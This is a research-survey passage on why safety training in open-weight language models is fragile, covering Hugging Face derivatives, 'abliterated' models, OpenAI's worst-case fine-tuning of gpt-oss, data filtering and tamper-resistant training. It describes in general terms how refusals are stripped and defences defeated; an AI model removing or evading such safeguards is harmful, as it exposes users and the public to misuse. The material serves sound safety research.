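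The training also differed. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for their main tests. Their one comparison with full fine-tuning used steps a tenth as large as those of Guo and colleagues, and even the riskiest examples raised compliance only to 10.7% in that comparison. Plausibly, the choice of examples matters when training is gentle, while rougher training does damage with almost any data. Testing the new score under the settings Guo and colleagues used would help settle this.

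### Whether better training could remove the fragility

In all of these accounts, a small, concentrated change can undo refusals. They may describe the same event at different levels, since a shift along a few directions in the weights could alter the late layers and so change the first words of an answer. Guo and colleagues found that a few directions hold most of the sensitivity, and Springer and colleagues independently found the same. No experiment here follows a single fine-tuning run through all these levels, so the connection is still a conjecture.

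The main dispute is whether the loss is inevitable. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how far fine-tuning can improve ability without reducing safety. But in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found that poor training choices often cause the problem. They reduced unsafe responses by selecting a better learning rate (the size of each update), batch size and number of steps. The warm-up result on SAMSum supports their finding.

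For benign fine-tuning, the experiments favour Kim and colleagues' view. Several runs kept nearly all of a model's safety while improving its performance, so a theoretical limit may exist but need not be the reason a typical run goes wrong. Harmful fine-tuning is different because the data directly trains the model to comply, and even the deepened Llama 2-Chat lost most of its refusals.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Springer and colleagues used models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and the work on shallow safety and routing used models with 7 or 8 billion. Only the risk scores were tested on models above 8 billion. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the danger correctly for the 14-billion version, where compliance ranged from 55.1% down to 7.1%, and the 32-billion version, where it ranged from 28.9% down to 2.0%.

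For now, "aligned" usually refers to training that leaves refusals shallow. Developers could train refusals more deeply before release, and a label backed by tests of that training would be better evidence of safety than the current one. But whoever fine-tunes an open-weight checkpoint chooses the warm-up, the penalty and the data, and the developer can only recommend these choices.

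## Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face: what names and model cards reveal

Popular open-weight models have hundreds of derivatives. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 617 small add-ons for it (Han and Takahashi, 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter*). Anyone who searches the hub for a Llama model will find some of these alongside Meta's own checkpoints.

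It is less clear how often people download a derivative instead of the original. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) recorded 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 of its repositories of safety-modified models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million by September 2025. One user may download the same model many times, so neither figure is a count of people.

Derivatives often keep the word "Instruct". Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, and five have the word in their names, including Abliterated-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. "Abliterated" means that somebody edited the weights to stop the model from refusing requests, yet the name still includes "Instruct", which people may read as a sign of safety.

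### How many model cards mention safety

The NICT study, published in November 2026, includes a census of model cards. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 fine-tuned versions and add-ons of four small models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. They used a keyword filter to keep the 1,298 whose cards contained terms about fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" or "refusal". They then used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to answer four yes-or-no questions about what each remaining card documented.

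| The card documents | Cards | Share of all 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 39.7% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 39.4% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 13.5% |
| Safety-related intent or measures | 147 | 5.5% |

The 5.5% figure assumes that none of the 1,390 cards removed by the filter documented safety. This is reasonable because the filter searched for words such as "safety" and "alignment", though it could have missed a card that used other terms. Among the cards passed to the language model, the share was 11.3%. For derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the overall share was 9.7% (324 of 3,353), somewhat higher than 5.5%.

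A card can also get a "yes" on safety without reporting a test result, even if the model was changed to make it less safe. In their notes on individual models, Han and Takahashi record "refusal removal" as safety information. The share of cards that report a safety test of the derivative itself must be smaller, but the census doesn't measure it. The researchers found no safety note on Alibaba's own card for Qwen3-1.7B either, so the omission isn't limited to hobbyists.

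A second analysis seems to contradict this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for their International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found that 498 had a model card and counted 376 of the 500 (75.2%) as having "safety-specific fields", but they still argue that the cards are inadequate.

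Most of the gap probably comes from the method, though popular models may well have better cards than obscure derivatives. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks, and many of the words are very common. "Capabilities" counts towards information security and "synthetic" towards abusive content, so a card that praises a model's capabilities or mentions synthetic training data would count as discussing safety. The two most frequent categories, whose keyword lists both include a form of "capability", were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256).

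The 75.2% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of popular cards that mention safety at all. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions under which safety gets worse.

A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords on its card. The developer mattered a good deal. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords, while Qwen cards had few. A company can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card.

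Only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. These policies set rules for users but don't show what the model will refuse to do.

### Eight relatives of one small Llama

Han and Takahashi also tested some of the models, so names and cards can be compared with behaviour. Their safety score averages results on five public test sets, which cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). A score of 100 means that no attack succeeded. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8, and the table shows how far below that the related models scored.

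| Model | What it is | Safety note on its card | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's pre-trained model | Meta's standard safety text | 17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversational model trained on a content-safety dataset | Content safety | 14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Trained to call software functions | None | 5.7 |
| code-instruct | Trained to write code | None | 3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Trained to assess cyber threats | Human oversight | 2.0 |
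| Abliterated | Refusals removed on purpose | Refusal removal | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Trained to call software functions | Safety documented | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions and reason in steps | None | 6.2 gained |

The mean loss was 4.9 points, or about 3.1 points without the pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B. That model never had instruction training and is a parent of the Instruct model, not a derivative.

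The four derivatives whose cards had a safety note lost 4.8 points on average, while the three without one lost 0.8. The groups are tiny and Aegis accounts for most of the difference, but there is no sign in these scores that a safety note predicts a safer model. Han and Takahashi reach the same conclusion from their wider results.

Aegis has the strangest result in the table. Its maker trained it on a content-safety dataset from Nvidia, but it lost more than seven times as many points as the model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed.

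Another measurement from the study may explain this. Han and Takahashi compared some of each model's weights with those of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Aegis, code-instruct and the pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B all differed by 18.3%, while the other five derivatives differed by between 0.9% and 3.8%. The makers of Aegis and code-instruct most likely started from the pre-trained model, although Han and Takahashi do not draw this conclusion.

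If so, Aegis never had Meta's safety training to lose. It scored 3.3 points higher than its probable parent, so the content-safety data may have helped a little. The five derivatives other than Aegis and code-instruct lost an average of only 0.9 points. The headline figure of 4.9 would then mostly reflect the difference between a model with Meta's post-training and models that never had it.

The names are unreliable even as a guide to which model each one was built from. A reader who used the word "instruct" to work out which model had inherited Meta's safety training would be wrong about both code-instruct and CyberXP_Agent_Llama_3.2_1B. The maker of code-instruct (in full, llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct) probably added the word because of the new training on coding instructions. CyberXP_Agent_Llama_3.2_1B doesn't have "Instruct" in its name, but its weights are close to those of Meta's Instruct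 model.

### How far to trust the scores

Differences of a few points in the table mean very little. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, but in a check covering about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22.4%. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would agree 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi also found answers that the majority had marked as compliant although they opened with a refusal. They treat the exact point values as rough, and the results can't reliably rank, say, Abliterated against code-instruct.

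Every model also received the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fairer but probably hides some of the damage fine-tuning did to safety, since adding a safety prompt sharply reduced harmful compliance in earlier experiments on maths-trained Llama 2. The prompt may also have helped models that had learned to follow instructions more than it helped the pre-trained one, which could explain why code-instruct scored 14.4 points above its probable parent after training only on code.

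The study's results for larger models also cast doubt on its test. Han and Takahashi tested four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, three of them built to refuse less often, yet the average safety loss was only 2.3 points. The original Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.0, almost the same as Meta's far smaller Llama. Since the test barely registered deliberate attempts to reduce refusals, it is unlikely to detect a modest accidental loss of safety.

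Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B gained an average of 0.7 points in safety, but individual results varied widely. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, lost 13.5 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model trained to call functions, gained 18.5. Qwen3-1.7B-FC also did 29.7 points worse at answering harmless requests, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse in general. A model fine-tuned on harmful data lost only 2.7 points.

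These averages don't represent Hugging Face as a whole, because Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand, mostly from those with well-documented cards, and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The study supports the claim that derivatives of the same model can differ widely more strongly than it supports any particular figure for how much fine-tuning lowers safety. The controlled experiments with Alpaca and Dolly are better evidence of what fine-tuning causes, because those researchers knew the starting checkpoint and the data.

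The NICT study mainly aimed to produce a patch for derivatives whose training history is unknown. Han and Takahashi computed the patch once from the Instruct model and attached it to every related model without further training. The eight Llama models' average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the Instruct model's 55.8. The patched models refused slightly more harmless requests, and three of the eight did worse overall once helpfulness and ability were included. The researchers computed the patch using prompts from the same test sets, so it may work less well on other requests. For any release where safety matters, they still want the derivative tested with and without the patch.

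### Models that say their refusals are gone

Labels such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" are more informative. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a researcher at Drexel University searched Hugging Face for these and similar words in names, tags and model cards. The search ran up to September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, on a platform with more than two million models.

The number of distinct modified models is probably well below 8,608. The search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't imply that anyone removed refusals. More than half of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Some accounts specialise in converting and hosting models, and one of them, mradermacher, hosted 1,593 of the repositories. However, a keyword search misses any modified model whose maker doesn't describe the change.

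The study then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, nearly all plainly worded. GPT-5 graded the answers and, on a sample of 300, agreed with the researcher 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

The unmodified models' average compliance rate may look high for models with safety training. Part of it comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which complied with 39% of the requests. The rest came largely from requests about matters that Chinese law regulates, such as deepfakes and social stability. The unmodified models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, including help with phishing, while the modified models complied with more than 75% of them.

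The 20 models were not a random sample either. One was chosen from each model family, with a preference for large and recent models, and they were compared with only five originals. But a gap of 61 percentage points is far too large for the selection to explain, so when a model is labelled as lacking refusals, the label is usually accurate.

This is hard to reconcile with the NICT result, in which the abliterated Llama lost only 1.9 points. But the Drexel test did not add a common safety prompt, used a much more reliable judge, and covered mostly far larger models. Removal may also have worked poorly on that one small Llama. The label gives the direction of a change but not its size, and compliance varied considerably even among the 20 modified models.

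The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to an NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The report attributes part of the growth to Heretic, a tool that can automatically remove a model's refusals in minutes. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

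These figures don't form a single trend, because the July count covers more tags than the May count and the 8,608 from the year before came from a broader search. The tenfold rise since 2024 is the most useful comparison because it follows one term, though part of it may come from makers switching to "abliterated" from older words such as "uncensored".

### How Hugging Face applies its content policy

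Hugging Face's rules could cover some of these models. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors platforms' terms, users must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything. The platform can remove content and suspend accounts. Clear violations of the policy or the law are "subject to immediate action", according to the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces.

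Thousands of models with their refusals removed have stayed online. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, writes in its *Hugging Face* guide that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that users have reportedly uploaded models that can produce non-consensual sexual material and other harmful content.

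A single removal is weak evidence, but it suggests that the platform acts more on a model's advertised purpose than on its lack of refusals. One argument for that approach is that models without guardrails have legitimate uses. People quoted by WYSU mention cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, also argues that a few large companies would otherwise decide what is acceptable. But the same report describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

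Stricter enforcement could reach most of the downloads quickly, because 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8% of the tracked downloads of modified models in the Drexel data. But enforcement would also give makers a reason to drop the words that moderators search for, and companies trying to avoid such models would then lose their easiest way to spot them. Weidmann is already preparing to keep Heretic available if platforms take abliterated models down.

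### What a name can carry

A model's name can include its parent model, its size and perhaps how it was modified. The naming studies took "instruct" to describe such a modification. A safety result applies only to one test and one set of weights, which is too much detail to fit in a name.

Even an accurate lineage is a poor guide to how a derivative model behaves. Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-v2-FC both appear to descend from Meta's Instruct model, and both names indicate this. Their safety scores in the NICT test differed by nearly 12 points.

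A hospital or school that wants a model to refuse some requests knows to avoid one labeled "uncensored". A model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose usually has no such warning. Its maker names it after the new skill, such as "code" or "FC", and may not know that its refusals have weakened. The lack of a warning therefore doesn't mean a model is safe. Some deliberately modified models also have unremarkable names, such as BlackSheep-24B, one of the more compliant models in the Drexel test.

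The model card is a better place for this information, and Chae and colleagues propose a template for it. The template states that safety properties apply only to one release and "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives. Anyone who fine-tunes the model is expected to update or replace the card, test the model again and mark which parts of the old card are still valid. The template has fields for the parent model, for other models that generated the training data, and for observed behaviour, such as the share of direct harmful requests the model refuses.

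Chae and colleagues put lineage ahead of test scores and make safety benchmarks optional, which suits small developers who can't afford much testing. But the parent model's identity left most of the variation among the Llama derivatives unexplained, which is a reason to give the section on observed behaviour at least as much weight as lineage.

Because developers would fill in the template themselves, they could leave out whatever looks bad. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest outside audits and checks by the platform. Developers may also leave most of a form several pages long blank, since only 13.5% of derivatives in the NICT census had a card that documented even the training dataset. A single required line saying whether anyone has tested the model's safety since its last change would be much easier to fill in.

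Platforms could record some of the lineage automatically. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable metadata that stays with a model when people fine-tune and re-upload it, along with digitally signed model cards. Such records could show which checkpoint Aegis came from without anyone comparing its weights.

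## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: testing and protecting the modified model

A model card can describe a derivative only after somebody has made it, and the derivatives that matter most don't exist yet when a developer is about to publish weights. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer should therefore assess a range of possible variants instead of one finished model.

Some developers and researchers have responded by privately building the most dangerous derivative they can and testing it before they release the original model. Others work on durable safeguards, which are safety measures meant to survive changes to the weights.

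### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, both trained to refuse harmful requests. Because refusal tests cover only the released version, OpenAI's researchers also attacked a near-final copy of the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach malicious fine-tuning.

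OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have skilled staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The people who altered Llama 2-Chat for under $200 had far fewer resources.

The simpler attack only removed refusals. After further training that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A determined attacker could therefore undo OpenAI's safety training, as the team had expected. They wanted to know how much help the model could give once it stopped refusing.

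They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find the upper limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, covers both fields and sets a "High" threshold for each. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

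For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of it made with experts. They then compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
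| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing problems in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

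The released gpt-oss got a misleading score of zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. It still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even after training on data made for that purpose. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

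The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles solved by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. The model's score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model the team tested in simulated computer networks scored 0% unless it got hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain that browsing and removing refusals had helped most in biology but made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

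More attempts would help an attacker somewhat. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

### The case for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the case for release on two findings. First, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training, so an attacker would gain little from the new release.

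The comparison was strict on OpenAI because the team tested rival open-weight models as released, while gpt-oss had undergone malicious fine-tuning that might have raised the rivals' scores too. However, gpt-oss was significantly better than its open rivals on TroubleshootingBench even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. They also list reasons why their attack may have fallen short of the worst case, including small training sets and fairly simple tools.

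The argument from existing models has a weakness that better measurement wouldn't fix: small increases in capability can add up. If developers accept any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model, ten such releases could raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this creep and say that developers must also consider the absolute level of risk.

The comparison also goes out of date. Amazon (2026) published benchmark scores for leading models when it released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a coding test called DeepSWE (77.9 to 71.2), but much lower on a science test (35.7 to 67.9). Although these scores don't measure help with weapons or cyberattacks, they show that open models have moved well beyond the group OpenAI used in 2025, so a developer can't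 reuse OpenAI's results to justify a new release.

OpenAI's tests also cover only two fields, so they don't measure how much a modified gpt-oss would help with fraud, harassment or self-harm, which are more likely concerns for a school or shop.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since the release. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings, because the team assumed that people would make such versions. The company's safety testing is not evidence that gpt-oss would keep refusing after modification.

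### Tests by other developers

Few developers seem to have published anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026) that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The paper's 22 authors come from universities, companies and government institutes, so they would probably have known of another prominent example.

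At least one has appeared since. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give. The company says refusals can't count as a durable safeguard. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release.

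The post is less informative than OpenAI's paper because it gives the conclusions without scores and doesn't describe how much training or money went into the attack. The company relies on the same comparison with existing models, though it calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful capabilities easier to use.

Amazon's comparison for Ergo includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small, all newer than the models in Casper and colleagues' survey. No later survey appears to cover these releases, so it is unclear how many of their developers have tested a modified version. In a framework written with Concordia AI, GLM's developer, Z.AI, describes worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. But that is a recommendation, and according to Transformer's article,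 developers still make release decisions on their own judgment, with no shared standards.

### The safety gap

A test on OpenAI's scale is beyond most developers. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, built a cheaper one that removes a model's safeguards without trying to teach it anything new. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, start from the idea that a model is dangerous only if it both knows something harmful and will share it. They define its effective dangerous capability as

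$$E = a \times c$$

where $a$ is the share of questions on a hazardous subject that it answers correctly and $c$ is its harmful-compliance rate. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

$$G = E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}$$

Two hypothetical models both comply with 4% of harmful requests as released and with 90% after someone removes their safeguards. Removing the safeguards doesn't change the models' knowledge.

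| Invented model | Accuracy | $E$ before | $E$ after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Large | 80% | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Before removal, the models look almost equally safe. Afterwards the large one is much more dangerous, because it has more knowledge to share.

The real results followed this pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five instruct models from the Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they used 283 openly dangerous questions.

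*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and that removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give an effective dangerous capability of about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. The gap between the original and modified models also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

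This is a strong reason not to rely on tests of the released version. Better refusals can hide an increase in dangerous knowledge from one model size to the next, so a developer who tests only with the safeguards in place may miss it. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The measure is rough. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right and, if it always complied, would score 0.25. The trend with size still holds, since the larger models were much further above chance. A more serious problem is that picking the right answer from a list is easier than giving someone usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones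 used to test their knowledge.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't detect. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models declined less. Abliteration barely changed the quality of these answers.

Even so, the toolkit could make this kind of testing routine. It is free, and it can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs. It doesn't train the model in new skills or teach it to use a browser, so testing with it should give a lower estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve than OpenAI's method does.

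### Deep Ignorance: removing the knowledge instead of the willingness

A model that never learned the dangerous material would have less of it to output once its refusals were removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the relevant documents from the pre-training data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

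Pre-training data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little compute per document. The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched the pre-training data for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

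The researchers had two ways to handle the rest. The strict method discarded them all, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless. The more careful method passed them to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, that could distinguish ordinary biology texts from worrying ones. The team used the strict method for the main pre-training data in both filtered models, and the classifier only for a shorter final phase in one of them. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

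They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on biothreat questions, and no better than chance in a version of the test that didn't show them a list of possible answers. The researchers used that version because simple guessing strategies work well on the ordinary multiple-choice test. For example, always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right.

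The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to later training. The researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The best earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, had lasted a few hundred steps at most.

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats either. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Developers who fine-tune in good faith could therefore keep the protection that filtering provides without taking any special care.

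### How much protection filtering gives

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle would be getting good training data. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need material more sensitive than that, though nobody knows how much.

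Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a paper's abstract containing the answer before the question. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document needs the model less. Still, this is a serious gap now that models routinely search the web, and much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from the browser.

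Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of specific documents, from propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to help with any request. A model can learn to write a threatening message, for example, without rare documents. They examined another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

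The filtered models have had no instruction tuning, so people would not normally call them "instruct", "chat" or "aligned". Yet their lack of biothreat knowledge survived far more fine-tuning than the labelled models' refusals did in earlier experiments, which suggests that the label is almost unrelated to this kind of durability.

OpenAI's experience suggests that how the data is filtered matters. The company removed some harmful material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected without the reduction.

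The results probably differ partly because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their search terms caught. The models also differ greatly in size and ability, and a stronger model may work out some of what is missing. Casper and colleagues complain that such comparisons are difficult because model cards often don't state how much data the developer filtered.

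All the evidence for lasting protection in *Deep Ignorance* comes from tests on one subject, using small models not designed to compete with leading ones. Filtering may work less well for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The team that built the filter also ran the attacks, and they warn that different attacks might recover more of the filtered knowledge. They have published the models so that others can test them.

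### Tamper-resistant training and its retests

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't protect a model that already exists. Tamper-resistant training aims to protect such a model by simulating the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a well-known version, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

During training, the researchers repeatedly simulate a harmful fine-tuning run on a copy of the model. They measure how harmful the copy has become, then adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do less damage. In simplified form, they minimise

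$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $A(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $A$. The first term is the average harmfulness after an attack. The second term rises if the model gets worse at harmless tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Ordinary safety training optimizes only the model's behaviour before any attack, so it doesn't favour weights that are hard to change.

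Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to refusals and to restricting knowledge about weapons. They concluded that it was the first method to hold up under the tests they ran, and that progress on the problem was possible.

O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas. They left TAR out of their own comparison for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computing. Dombrowski and colleagues cite one of the same studies as showing that small changes to the training settings can be enough to defeat a supposedly tamper-resistant model. An attacker can try many settings after the defender has chosen which attacks to train the model against.

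Across the field, defences have also looked weaker when another team attacks them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result against another team's attacks is only several hundred training steps. Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the contrast. With 16 examples per step, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But Casper and colleagues also report that outside tests have broken methods designed to resist tampering, and that the methods that last longer tend to damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

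Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that safeguards resistant to fine-tuning failed against other modifications.

### What a developer would have to publish

No safeguard can be permanent if other people control the weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make removing it burdensome. A label can therefore support only a limited claim about modified models, and the evidence needed depends on the claim.

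| Claim about modified versions | What the developer would have to publish |
|---|---|
| Refusals usually survive ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful-compliance rates before and after training on several common kinds of data, with different settings and repeated runs |
| Refusals are hard to remove on purpose | The amount of data, computing and money at which each type of attack succeeded, including attacks other than fine-tuning, with results from an outside team |
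| A version without refusals gives little serious help in a named field | Capability scores after removing the refusals and training for that field, with realistic tools, and the names and dates of the models used for comparison |

Each result would also have to identify the exact checkpoint tested. A developer that relies on filtering should also report what it removed, how much it removed, and how it checked that the knowledge was gone.

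Fine-tuning alone is too narrow a test of the claim about deliberate removal. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider other changes too, including merging a model with others, pruning it (deleting some of its weights), compressing it and planting hidden triggers. Nobody can test every combination, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant. A developer should therefore list the changes it tested, so that readers can see what it left out.

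Publishing such results could help attackers, but a developer doesn't have to publish instructions for the attack. Wallace and colleagues described their attack only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. Outside testers could see the sensitive details under an agreement and publish their conclusions.

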